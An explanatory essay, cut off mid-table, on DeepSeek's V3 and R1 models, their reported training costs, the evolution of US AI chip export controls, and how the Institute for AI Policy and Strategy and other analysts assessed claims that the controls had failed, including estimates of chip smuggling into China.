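# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on DeepSeek and US chip export controls

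## DeepSeek's models, the chip rules and the think tank

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 as a subsidiary of his hedge fund, High-Flyer Capital Management. It released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Both performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time, and DeepSeek said V3 cost under $6 million to train. Since October 2022, the United States had been trying to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China through export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. Many commentators concluded from the two models that the controls had failed. Staff of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, responded to that claim and asked the US government for tighter rules.

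The controls target compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. How much compute a developer has depends mainly on the number and quality of its chips. Training a model takes one large block of compute. Inference, which means running the trained model to answer users or reason at length, takes additional compute for each question.

### V3 and R1

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek built V3. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or a piece of one). This design, called mixture-of-experts, splits much of the network into small parts and sends each token to a handful of them, so the model can be very large without needing a great deal of computation per token. The engineers also ran most of the heavy arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead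 of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles its speed. They trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

DeepSeek built R1 from its V3 base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team gave the base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. They rewarded correct final answers in the required format and left the reasoning unconstrained. During this training, the first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so the team added worked examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

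DeepSeek compared both models with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The scores below are percentages from the R1 paper.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.3 | 87.2 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 65.0 | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 16.0 | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
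| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 50.8 | 38.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Factual recall (SimpleQA) | 28.4 | 38.2 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

V3 was clearly ahead of both of its American rivals in mathematics and behind Claude in science and software. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and trailed it badly on factual recall. DeepSeek measured these results itself, except for o1's scores, which it took from OpenAI's reports because its team had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, provided some independent support. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model after the site adjusted for writing style. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* that September, listed the model's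 weaknesses: it could not use a search engine or a calculator, and it overthought easy questions.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that DeepSeek released its models' weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download and use freely under the MIT licence, but not the training data. "Open weights" is therefore a more accurate label than "open source".

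By 27 January DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost more than $600 billion in market value that day, the largest of several falls among US technology companies. Many early commentators argued that demand for chips might collapse if good models needed so little compute. Nvidia's share price mostly recovered within weeks, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

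### The $5.576 million

The figure that caused the alarm comes from a small table near the start of the V3 report. DeepSeek counted the hours its chips had worked on the model and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The last column below is calculated by simple division and assumes that the whole cluster worked on each stage.

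| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 54 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 57 days |

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns from the 14.8 trillion tokens. Context extension teaches it to handle longer inputs. Post-training turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions. DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 chip hours per trillion tokens is consistent with the first row, since 14.8 times that is 2,664,000 hours.

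Later summaries disagree about whether the $5.6 million includes post-training. CSIS, for example, says it covers only the final pre-training run and lists post-training among the omissions. But DeepSeek's table includes post-training in a separate column, at $10,000, so the error hardly affects the total.

The costs DeepSeek did leave out are much larger. According to the V3 report, the total excludes earlier research and trial runs used to test architectures, algorithms and data. It plausibly excludes some of the work on R1 too, because DeepSeek post-trained V3 on reasoning examples generated by an internal R1 model. The total also omits salaries, the cost of running the model for users and the purchase of the chips. By outside estimates, DeepSeek and its parent held far more than 2,048 chips. The $2 hourly rate is also an assumption. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost about $8.4 million.

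Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom CSIS quotes, thinks it is misleading to measure a model's cost by the market price of its final training run. CSIS agrees about the arithmetic but says DeepSeek was not deceptive, because the company had explained what it was counting. That seems right. The figure is a fair estimate of the cost of renting the chips for V3's last, successful run, but it leaves out what DeepSeek spent to become capable of that run. Comparisons such as the one in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1*, which puts V3 at a fiftieth of the cost of similar models, mean little unless both figures cover the same expenses.

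DeepSeek reports that training R1 took a further 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Most of that time went on running 512 chips for 198 hours to make R1-Zero and for another 80 hours to make R1. Counted this way, V3 and R1 together cost less than $6 million to train.

### What a Chinese company could buy, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of the chip rules on 7 October 2022. BIS said in its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military uses. The rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also lists weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses among the reasons.

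The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. That included the A100, then Nvidia's leading product, and the H100, which was about to replace it. Officials told CSIS that they had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017, and had thought Nvidia would need years to design a chip that exceeded only one limit.

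Nvidia needed far less time than that. Its chips carry tiny fuses that let the company switch off a faulty part after manufacture and still sell the rest. By blowing fuses on the A100, Nvidia lowered the chip's interconnect speed below the limit without reducing its processing power. The resulting chip, the A800, complied with the rules. The H800 took some redesign but followed the same idea. Former officials told CSIS that people inside the government had understood the problem by December 2022. The government did not fix it until October 2023.

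Slow interconnects matter in training, where thousands of chips must constantly swap results, and the V3 report shows how DeepSeek's engineers worked around them. V3's parts were spread across many machines, so the chips needed about as much time to communicate as to compute. The engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that makes the two happen at once, and they let the model send each token to at most four machines. The industry analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, treats these choices as strong evidence that DeepSeek did train on H800s, since they suit a chip with limited interconnect bandwidth.

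The second rule, of October 2023, dropped interconnect speed as a test, as the National Law Review explained at the time. Processing power alone could now bring a chip under control, and BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is processing power relative to the area of the chip. Export Compliance Daily set out the thresholds. In simplified form, a chip needed a licence in any of these cases:

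- its processing score was 4,800 or more;
- its score was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6;
- its score was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

BIS said it wanted to restrict chips that fell below the 2022 limits but could still train advanced AI with military applications. The new rule clearly covered the H800, which has nearly all of the H100's processing power. It still allowed a chip that scored between 1,600 and 2,400 with a density below 3.2, and Nvidia made the H20 to fall within those limits. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100 and H800 but has much less processing power. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

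| Period | Nvidia chips legal to sell to China | Chips under control |
|---|---|---|
| Before the October 2022 rule | A100 | none of these |
| October 2022 to autumn 2023 | A800, H800 | A100, H100 |
| Autumn 2023 to January 2025 | H20 | A100, H100, A800, H800 |

DeepSeek did not exist in the first of these periods, but High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to a *Financial Times* report that CSIS cites. In the second period, High-Flyer had about a year to buy H800s, and DeepSeek had less. After that, the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that either could legally import. Washington did not require a licence for it until after R1 came out. The H100 was never legal to sell to China.

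The rules governed sales, so a Chinese company that had bought H800s before the second rule took effect could keep using them. DeepSeek published V3 thirteen months after that. It reports using H800s for V3 and R1, plus some A100s for early experiments on a smaller model, and it or its parent could have bought all of these legally. There is a separate dispute over whether DeepSeek also had chips that nobody could legally have sold to it.

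The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a third rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 15 January 2025, five days before R1's release and in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework widened controls on the most powerful class of chips, added controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, and sorted countries into tiers. It did little to change what DeepSeek could import directly, since the H100 and H800 were already restricted and the H20 fell below the class of chips it covered. It mattered more for third countries, where Chinese companies might rent chips or through which chips might pass on their way to China.

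### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

IAPS grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had an AI governance team by mid-2023. Rethink Priorities announced that it had launched the institute in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The institute's launch statement shares much of its wording with the team's description of itself in *RP's AI Governance and Strategy Team* (2023). The two organisations were still connected in December 2025, when an IAPS staff document, *Benefits and Perks*, described Rethink Priorities as the body that legally supports the institute.

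IAPS stated its mission in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* as reducing the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI. It calls itself nonpartisan and takes no money from for-profit organisations, including chip makers and AI companies. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one of its funders, records in *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* that it recommended $2,916,898 for salaries and running costs under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

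At its launch, IAPS had teams for AI regulation, for compute governance, and for international governance and China. The compute team was already studying what the US export controls had achieved and which changes to the rules or their enforcement might help. The team has produced a primer on Chinese chip making and a report on chip smuggling into China, and it contributed to a working paper on smuggling led by Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. When the debate over DeepSeek began, IAPS had therefore already done a good deal of relevant work and was committed to the idea that better rules could make the controls succeed.

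Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the smuggling paper, is a former software engineer. Lawfare's profile *Erich Grunewald* lists him as a researcher on the compute policy team, and IAPS has since made him a senior researcher. Oscar Delaney was also on the staff. Peter Wildeford, a former data scientist and a professional forecaster, co-founded both Rethink Priorities and IAPS. He was the institute's chief advisory executive when R1 appeared and became its chief strategy officer later in 2025, as IAPS announced in *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. He has since left to become head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy organisation, according to MATS's profile *Peter Wildeford*.

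## Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

The answer depends on what one expects export controls to do. If the aim was to stop Chinese companies from building advanced AI, the controls failed, because DeepSeek built V3 and R1. A weaker aim is to slow those companies down, so that they reach a given level later, or at greater cost, than they would have with free access to chips. A government might also want only to keep its own companies ahead. That is different from slowing China, which could advance quickly and still trail. American companies could also lead for reasons unrelated to chips.

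Two prominent defences of the controls, both from late January 2025, did not claim that the controls could stop China. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, in a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote that AI capabilities would spread whatever Washington did and that the controls "buy valuable time". In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, wanted the controls to keep democracies at the front of AI development.

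### The case against the controls

Those who say the controls failed argue that DeepSeek built models close to the best American ones with only about two thousand chips, which were weaker than those its American rivals used. They conclude that a shortage of good chips does not keep a company from the frontier, so withholding them achieves little. *Does China's DeepSeek Mean U.S. AI Is Sunk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes the center's Jack Corrigan and Sam Bresnick as saying that Washington can restrict hardware but "cannot control the inventiveness of Chinese AI developers".

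John Villasenor went further in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), arguing that if DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate, the controls may have backfired in some respects. American labs with abundant compute have little reason to economise. DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not simply add more top chips, so they put their effort into training methods. Villasenor also worried that China would have both the hardware and the efficient methods once it learned to make leading-edge chips, which he thought was inevitable.

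CSET's *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model* summarises a milder version of this view from John Bansemer and Kyle Miller, who think that limits on compute probably prompted some of DeepSeek's optimisations, such as its memory management. This is hard to dispute, since a lab with H100s would have had less need of DualPipe, for example.

The full backfire claim requires much more. If the controls halved the compute DeepSeek could get, scarcity would have to make its methods more than twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been for the company to end up better off. Villasenor estimates neither the compute lost to the controls nor the efficiency gained from scarcity.

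Lin and Heim reply in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a RAND commentary first published in The Wire China, that scarcity also limits how many experiments a lab can run, and so how many improvements it can find. If having less compute led to better innovation, they argue, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field, and they don't. This is a good answer to the idea that scarcity makes a lab better overall, but a weaker one to the idea that it pushes a talented lab towards methods its richer rivals neglect. Heim and Huang add that DeepSeek may have needed a lot of compute to learn how to use less of it, since its engineers could test ideas on one of Asia's largest early clusters.

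### The response from IAPS

IAPS does not appear to have issued a formal paper on DeepSeek. Its reaction is in staff commentary and its policy papers on chips. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, a roundup of reactions from late January 2025, quotes one remark by Peter Wildeford. He wrote that watching "everyone lose their minds about Deepseek" did not reassure him that people would handle AI progress well. In that remark he was complaining about the panic, and he did not defend the chip rules.

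Oscar Delaney addressed the controls more directly, though briefly, in an article with Christopher Covino, then a senior policy advisor. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* appeared on the security news site The Cipher Brief while the White House was still preparing its AI Action Plan. They begin with DeepSeek, whose success in their view revealed how fragile the American lead was, and cite unnamed experts who put Chinese AI seven to ten months behind. They then argue that heavy American investment and "the compounding effects of semiconductor export controls" suggest the United States can keep its lead or even widen it.

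So the IAPS answer is a claim about keeping a lead. Covino and Delaney do not explain what compounds, or how, so the sentence gives a sceptic no reason to change their mind. Their range of seven to ten months matches the one Amodei had already given for the age of the American models that V3 came close to, and if he was one of their experts, the estimate came from a competitor of DeepSeek.

Most of the article is about theft. Covino and Delaney worry that Chinese hackers could steal models that American companies have built but not released. The thieves could then use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, to transfer much of the capability to a model that is cheap to run. DeepSeek had already distilled its own R1. Theft and distillation could let Chinese developers bypass the chip controls and benefit from billions of dollars of American research. Covino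 and Delaney therefore want US intelligence agencies to warn AI companies about attacks and the government to designate AI and advanced computing as critical infrastructure.

On the institute's own account, then, the controls can protect a lead that depends on compute only while nobody takes what the compute produced. Covino and Delaney also mention claims that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from ChatGPT. If that is true, some of V3's quality came from OpenAI's chips, and V3 is weaker evidence of what a lab can do with few chips of its own.

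### Few chips and weak chips

People outside IAPS wrote the more detailed replies. These replies are less independent of one another than they look, because Heim co-wrote both the ChinaTalk post and the RAND commentary.

Several of them dispute the premise that DeepSeek managed with very little. Heim and Huang point out that the $5.6 million covers only the final training run. Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only "a few $10M's" to train, whereas commentators had compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies spend. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given quality falls about fourfold a year, and he puts V3 behind the American models by a factor of about two in compute. On those figures, a lab following the normal trend could have trained something like V3 a year after those models for about an eighth of their cost.

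If Sonnet cost $30 million, Amodei's argument predicts an eighth of that, or $3.75 million, so V3 at $5.6 million was slightly more expensive than the trend would predict. But that result depends heavily on his fourfold annual rate. A 2020 paper from Amodei's own team put the gain from better algorithms at about 1.68-fold a year. He thinks the pace has risen since, and the older figure leaves out hardware. With 1.68 in place of 4, the expected cost is about $8.9 million, and V3 was much cheaper than the trend would predict. Whether DeepSeek's efficiency was ordinary or remarkable therefore depends on a rate that Amodei was guessing, though the comparison with billions is wrong at either rate.

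DeepSeek also had more chips than it used for V3. Amodei cites reports that it had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and he guesses that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had.

Heim and Huang say DeepSeek's H800 chips performed much like the H100 on the kind of work the company was doing. They say the real restrictions began in October 2023, when BIS closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the H800 to China. Lin and Heim call the H800 "an initial mistake now corrected". Gregory Allen, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, told Michigan Public (2025) that DeepSeek could have acquired all its chips before the controls began to have an effect.

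The most damaging reply to the failure argument is that V3 is almost no evidence about the 2023 rule, because DeepSeek could have bought its H800s before the rule took effect. But V3 is good evidence about the 2022 rule, under which Chinese companies could legally buy a chip nearly as useful as the one Washington had banned. Critics who said the controls had failed were right about that first year. And if V3 doesn't test the current rules, defenders can't cite it as proof that those rules work either.

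### The delay, and what DeepSeek's founder said

If earlier chip purchases explain V3, the effects of the 2023 rule should show up later. According to Heim and Huang, Chinese companies were still running data centers with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. They expected this difference to start hurting Chinese companies when their data centers needed upgrading or expanding.

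They also expect the controls to affect a whole industry more than any single training run. Even before models like R1 that reason at length, AI companies typically used 60–80% of their compute to serve models to users. A company short of chips might still train a good model but struggle to offer it widely, and it would have less compute for generating synthetic data to help train the next one. There was a hint of this within days of the panic, when Zvi Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, found R1 slow after many people began using it, though DeepSeek blamed a large-scale malicious attack.

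The argument that export controls take time to work can excuse any result unless it comes with a date, and Amodei gave one. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $100 billion. On this view, it was no surprise that a Chinese lab had tens of thousands of chips in 2024, and this proved little about the contest to build that more powerful AI.

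The best evidence that the controls were already hurting DeepSeek came from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips," he said in a remark that Heim and Huang quote. Tim Fist, who led the working paper on smuggling to which IAPS contributed, repeated the remark in testimony to the House science committee. Fist went much further than the remark supports, calling the controls the main and perhaps only obstacle to Chinese parity in AI. The remark shows that the person who knew DeepSeek's needs best thought chips were its tightest constraint. That is evidence that the controls slowed DeepSeek, but it doesn't establish by how much, or that DeepSeek would otherwise have caught up.

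Heim and Huang also quote Liang on a fourfold disadvantage in compute. He said his side needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and twice as much again because it used data less efficiently. The fourfold figure describes weaker methods and data, though it is easy to misread as a count of missing chips. It also fits poorly with the backfire argument, because it implies that a Chinese lab under the embargo used compute less efficiently than its rivals.

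Amodei, Heim and Huang all defend the controls, but they disagree about how much a lack of compute constrained DeepSeek. Amodei writes that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies" and that the controls were not the main reason it innovated. Heim and Huang call the compute gap its primary constraint. If Amodei is right, the controls had barely slowed DeepSeek by the end of 2024. Both positions can be true only if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 but too few for what it wanted to do next. That may well have been the case, and Amodei did expect the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters.

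### Who gains from efficiency

Labs with plenty of chips can use efficient methods too. Heim and Huang distinguish between two results of an efficiency gain: an "access effect", which lets smaller players reach a given capability, and a "performance effect", which lets the owners of large clusters build something stronger. An analysis in Just Security likewise concludes that DeepSeek's advances make compute more important. Amodei expects companies to put every saving into a smarter model at the same enormous cost.

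Suppose one lab has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000 of the same kind. What each can build depends on its effective compute, which is the number of chips it has multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Then somebody discovers a tenfold efficiency gain.

| Who adopts the gain | Larger lab | Smaller lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Both labs, in full | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 to 1 |
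| Smaller lab in full, larger lab by half (fivefold) | 500,000 | 100,000 | 5 to 1 |
| Smaller lab only | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 to 1 |

When both labs adopt the gain, the smaller lab reaches the effective compute that the larger one started with. Anyone comparing it with the larger lab's last published model would conclude that chips had stopped mattering. But the larger lab also has ten times as much effective compute as before, so the ratio between them is unchanged. The argument that the controls failed holds only if the real situation is close to the bottom row of the table.

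DeepSeek made the bottom row unlikely by publishing its methods and weights, which let American labs adopt whatever they had not already found. Secrecy would hinder DeepSeek more than the American labs, because the leading American companies publish much less. A lab with few chips can still learn a lot from watching its rivals. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, considers whether such learning could make up for having less compute. It concludes that this probably would not work if the gap were tenfold. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep working during that time. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still used much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying had not removed the need for trial and error.

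However, Mowshowitz quotes a ChinaTalk summary from the time, according to which "chasers" need only a tenth of the compute that pioneers do. If so, this would cancel out the smaller lab's whole disadvantage in chips in the example, and it could repeat whatever the larger lab had just done. It would stay behind, but perhaps never by much. That would be good enough if the policy's aim were to keep the lead, but disappointing if the aim were to slow China down. Epoch AI's evidence on experiments makes it doubtful that chasers need as little as a tenth of the compute.

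### The gap since DeepSeek

By 2026 there were test results, which were better evidence than forecasts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek-V4 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, with the lag growing. People who argued that the controls would take time to have an effect had predicted this. However, CAISI is in the same department as BIS, which administers the controls.

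Critics give a different estimate of the gap between the two countries' best models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, while Washington kept tightening the rules. Part of the disagreement is over the starting point. If the gap started at the seven to ten months that Covino and Delaney cited, CAISI's figure of eight months would mean that it had changed very little.

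The critics also note that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026. But they attribute this largely to price, so the ranking is poor evidence about capability. DeepSeek has stayed cheap. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, describes a chart in which a July 2026 version of its V4 Flash model costs about three cents per task, while models of similar or lower quality cost ten times as much. Several American models scored higher, as did two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

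CAISI tested only one company's model, so if Kimi K3 or another Chinese model is better, DeepSeek's lag overstates China's. But as Heim and Huang noted in 2025, American companies keep their best capabilities private, so comparing public models can understate the gap.

Even an agreed figure for China's lag would not show what the controls had caused, because that depends on where Chinese AI would be without them. An eight-month lag might have been two months if Chinese labs could have bought any chip they liked, or it might still have been eight because American companies started earlier and spend more. Similarly, the gap could narrow if the controls did nothing, or even if they kept China from overtaking the US.

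Months are also an awkward unit. In the example above, suppose that methods improve fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, and neither lab buys more chips. The tenfold ratio is then a lag of about 20 months, because effective compute takes that long to grow tenfold. If both labs also triple their chips every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the same ratio is a lag of only 11 months. The lag has nearly halved, although the smaller lab still has exactly a tenth of the chips. The gap in months could therefore shrink just because the whole field had sped up.

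Another benchmark would be less useful than direct evidence of how many chips DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals obtained, how they got them, and whether they delayed training runs or limited their services because they could not get more.

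## Legal, stockpiled and smuggled chips

A Chinese AI lab can get compute in five main ways, and reliance on each would point to a different weakness in the controls.

| Route | Example | Weakness it would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase | Buying H800s under the 2022 rule | The rule set its limits badly |
| Stockpiling | Buying A100s before October 2022 for later use | The rule came too late |
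| Smuggling | Bringing H100s into China | Enforcement is weak |
| Remote access | Renting H100s in a data center abroad | The rule restricts where chips go, but not who uses them |
| Chinese-made chips | Using Huawei's Ascend chips | A ban on American sales cannot stop Chinese production |

The H800 illustrates two of these faults, since it slipped under a badly set limit and Chinese companies could stockpile it before BIS acted.

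Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia legally delivered roughly one million chips to China in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Huawei can close the gap. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, those chips would provide only about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

The routes also affect one another. While the A800 and H800 were legal, they were so close to the A100 and H100 that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling, according to reporting that CSIS cites. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen likewise knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that big H100 operations were under way by early 2024. When BIS corrected its threshold, it gave Chinese buyers a reason to smuggle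 and made the policy's success depend much more on enforcement.

### DeepSeek's chips

The best-known count of DeepSeek's chips comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. The table uses CSIS's breakdown of the count, which also includes the older A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021. It adds a rough conversion into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing power.

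| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,000 | Legal when High-Flyer bought them |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Legal until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,000 | Legal until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never legal to sell to China |

On these figures, only one chip in six was illegal to sell to China, but those chips supplied more than a third of the computing power. DeepSeek would have benefited from one rule that came late, another that was badly drawn, and weak enforcement.

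Only the H100 row implies a breach of the rules, and the evidence for it is thin. Patel and colleagues introduce their numbers with "we believe", and CSIS describes their sources as anonymous people in the industry. Patel and colleagues also mention orders for H20s, so DeepSeek may not yet have had all 30,000 of those chips. Since High-Flyer shares the chips and uses some for trading, even an accurate count would overstate how many DeepSeek had for building models.

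The first R1 paper did not give the compute used, which Patel and colleagues saw as another clue. They thought DeepSeek had left it out because it would reveal more chips than the company wanted to admit. The figure DeepSeek later published for R1 is small enough for its legal chips to have covered. But that figure is self-reported, and CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have every reason to hide H100s if it had them.

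University of Virginia researchers reported in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) that they found "no technical evidence" that DeepSeek had got around the controls. They calculated that its training methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but could not confirm that it had used those chips. It is hard to tell from a finished model what hardware trained it, so they recommended looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead. Their finding supports DeepSeek's account of V3 without ruling out H100s elsewhere in its data centers.

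Grunewald, the IAPS researcher who has written most about smuggling, did not accuse DeepSeek of it. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) accept that DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 on H800s, but call it "wrong" to conclude from the models that the controls had failed. They make the same point about timing as Heim and Huang, and estimate that the chips DeepSeek bought before October 2023 were only 10 to 30% less powerful than the versions sold elsewhere. They also argue that DeepSeek's models would have been even better with better chips.

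This defence is more specific than that of Grunewald's IAPS colleagues Covino and Delaney. But Grunewald and Fist support their second reason only by citing Heim and Huang, and they don't estimate how much better the models would have been.

### Reports of smuggled Blackwells

Stronger allegations followed about Blackwell chips, which succeeded Nvidia's Hopper generation and which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. It cited six people with knowledge of the matter, who said the chips had passed through data centers in countries that could legally buy them.

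A senior Trump administration official then told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, which were probably in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). According to the Arab News version of the story, the official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, which would make it hard for outsiders to check the claim by examining the model.

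Both reports rely on unnamed people and may share sources. If they are right, the number of chips matters. Epoch AI's conversions imply that one B200, a leading Blackwell chip, has about as much computing power as two and a half H100s, so a thousand B200s would have more than the whole cluster that trained V3.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of smugglers building fake data centers to deceive it and then moving them elsewhere. Gizmodo reported that Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursues every tip. The statement covers only one alleged method and does not rule out that DeepSeek has Blackwells. In response to earlier smuggling reports, Nvidia had said that it insists that customers and partners obey the export rules and that illicit trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit".

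### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

IAPS began estimating the scale of smuggling before it became large. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected only hundreds of controlled chips to enter China that year. They thought a determined effort could bring in 5,500 in 2025 if the United States took no new countermeasures, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000. They wrote that many shell companies could place small orders, or a few real cloud companies could act as fronts and buy in bulk.

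Later that month Fist and Grunewald built on the IAPS report in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. In their second paper, which CNAS published in collaboration with IAPS in June 2025, their median estimate for 2024 was around 140,000. The H800 was still legal when the 2023 report appeared, which explains part of the elevenfold increase. The early range for 2025, from 150 to 200,000 chips, included numbers like 140,000 but was too wide to exclude much.

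Grunewald and Fist give four arguments that chips are smuggled on a large scale. The first is that $570 million of American chips went from China to Russia in 2022 despite sanctions, up from $51 million a year earlier. This shows that Chinese traders will evade US rules, but those were mostly ordinary chips, and they were leaving China rather than entering it.

They also argue from incentives. Only two of the 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. This is good evidence that Chinese labs prefer American hardware, although they could buy some of that hardware legally.

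Journalists have reported more direct evidence. Grunewald and Fist count six news outlets with evidence of large-scale smuggling. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, and Singapore charged three people over servers worth $390 million. A Chinese start-up founder guessed in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China.

Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be 98,400 chips, in line with the paper's figure of around 100,000. But few sellers gave their stock, some listings were probably fake, and several sellers could have been advertising the same chips. Grunewald and Fist call the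 data patchy and treat it mainly as proof that a market exists.

They also point to Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's revenue, which they think is far more than the region's AI companies needed. A note to the paper gives Nvidia's explanation that customers used Singapore for billing and that chips shipped there brought in under 2% of revenue. This greatly weakens the comparison.

### The model and its weakest inputs

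To estimate a total from this partial evidence, Grunewald and Fist ran a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the number of smuggled chips, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. The simulation uses the two routes from the 2023 IAPS report.

| Route | Input | Range |
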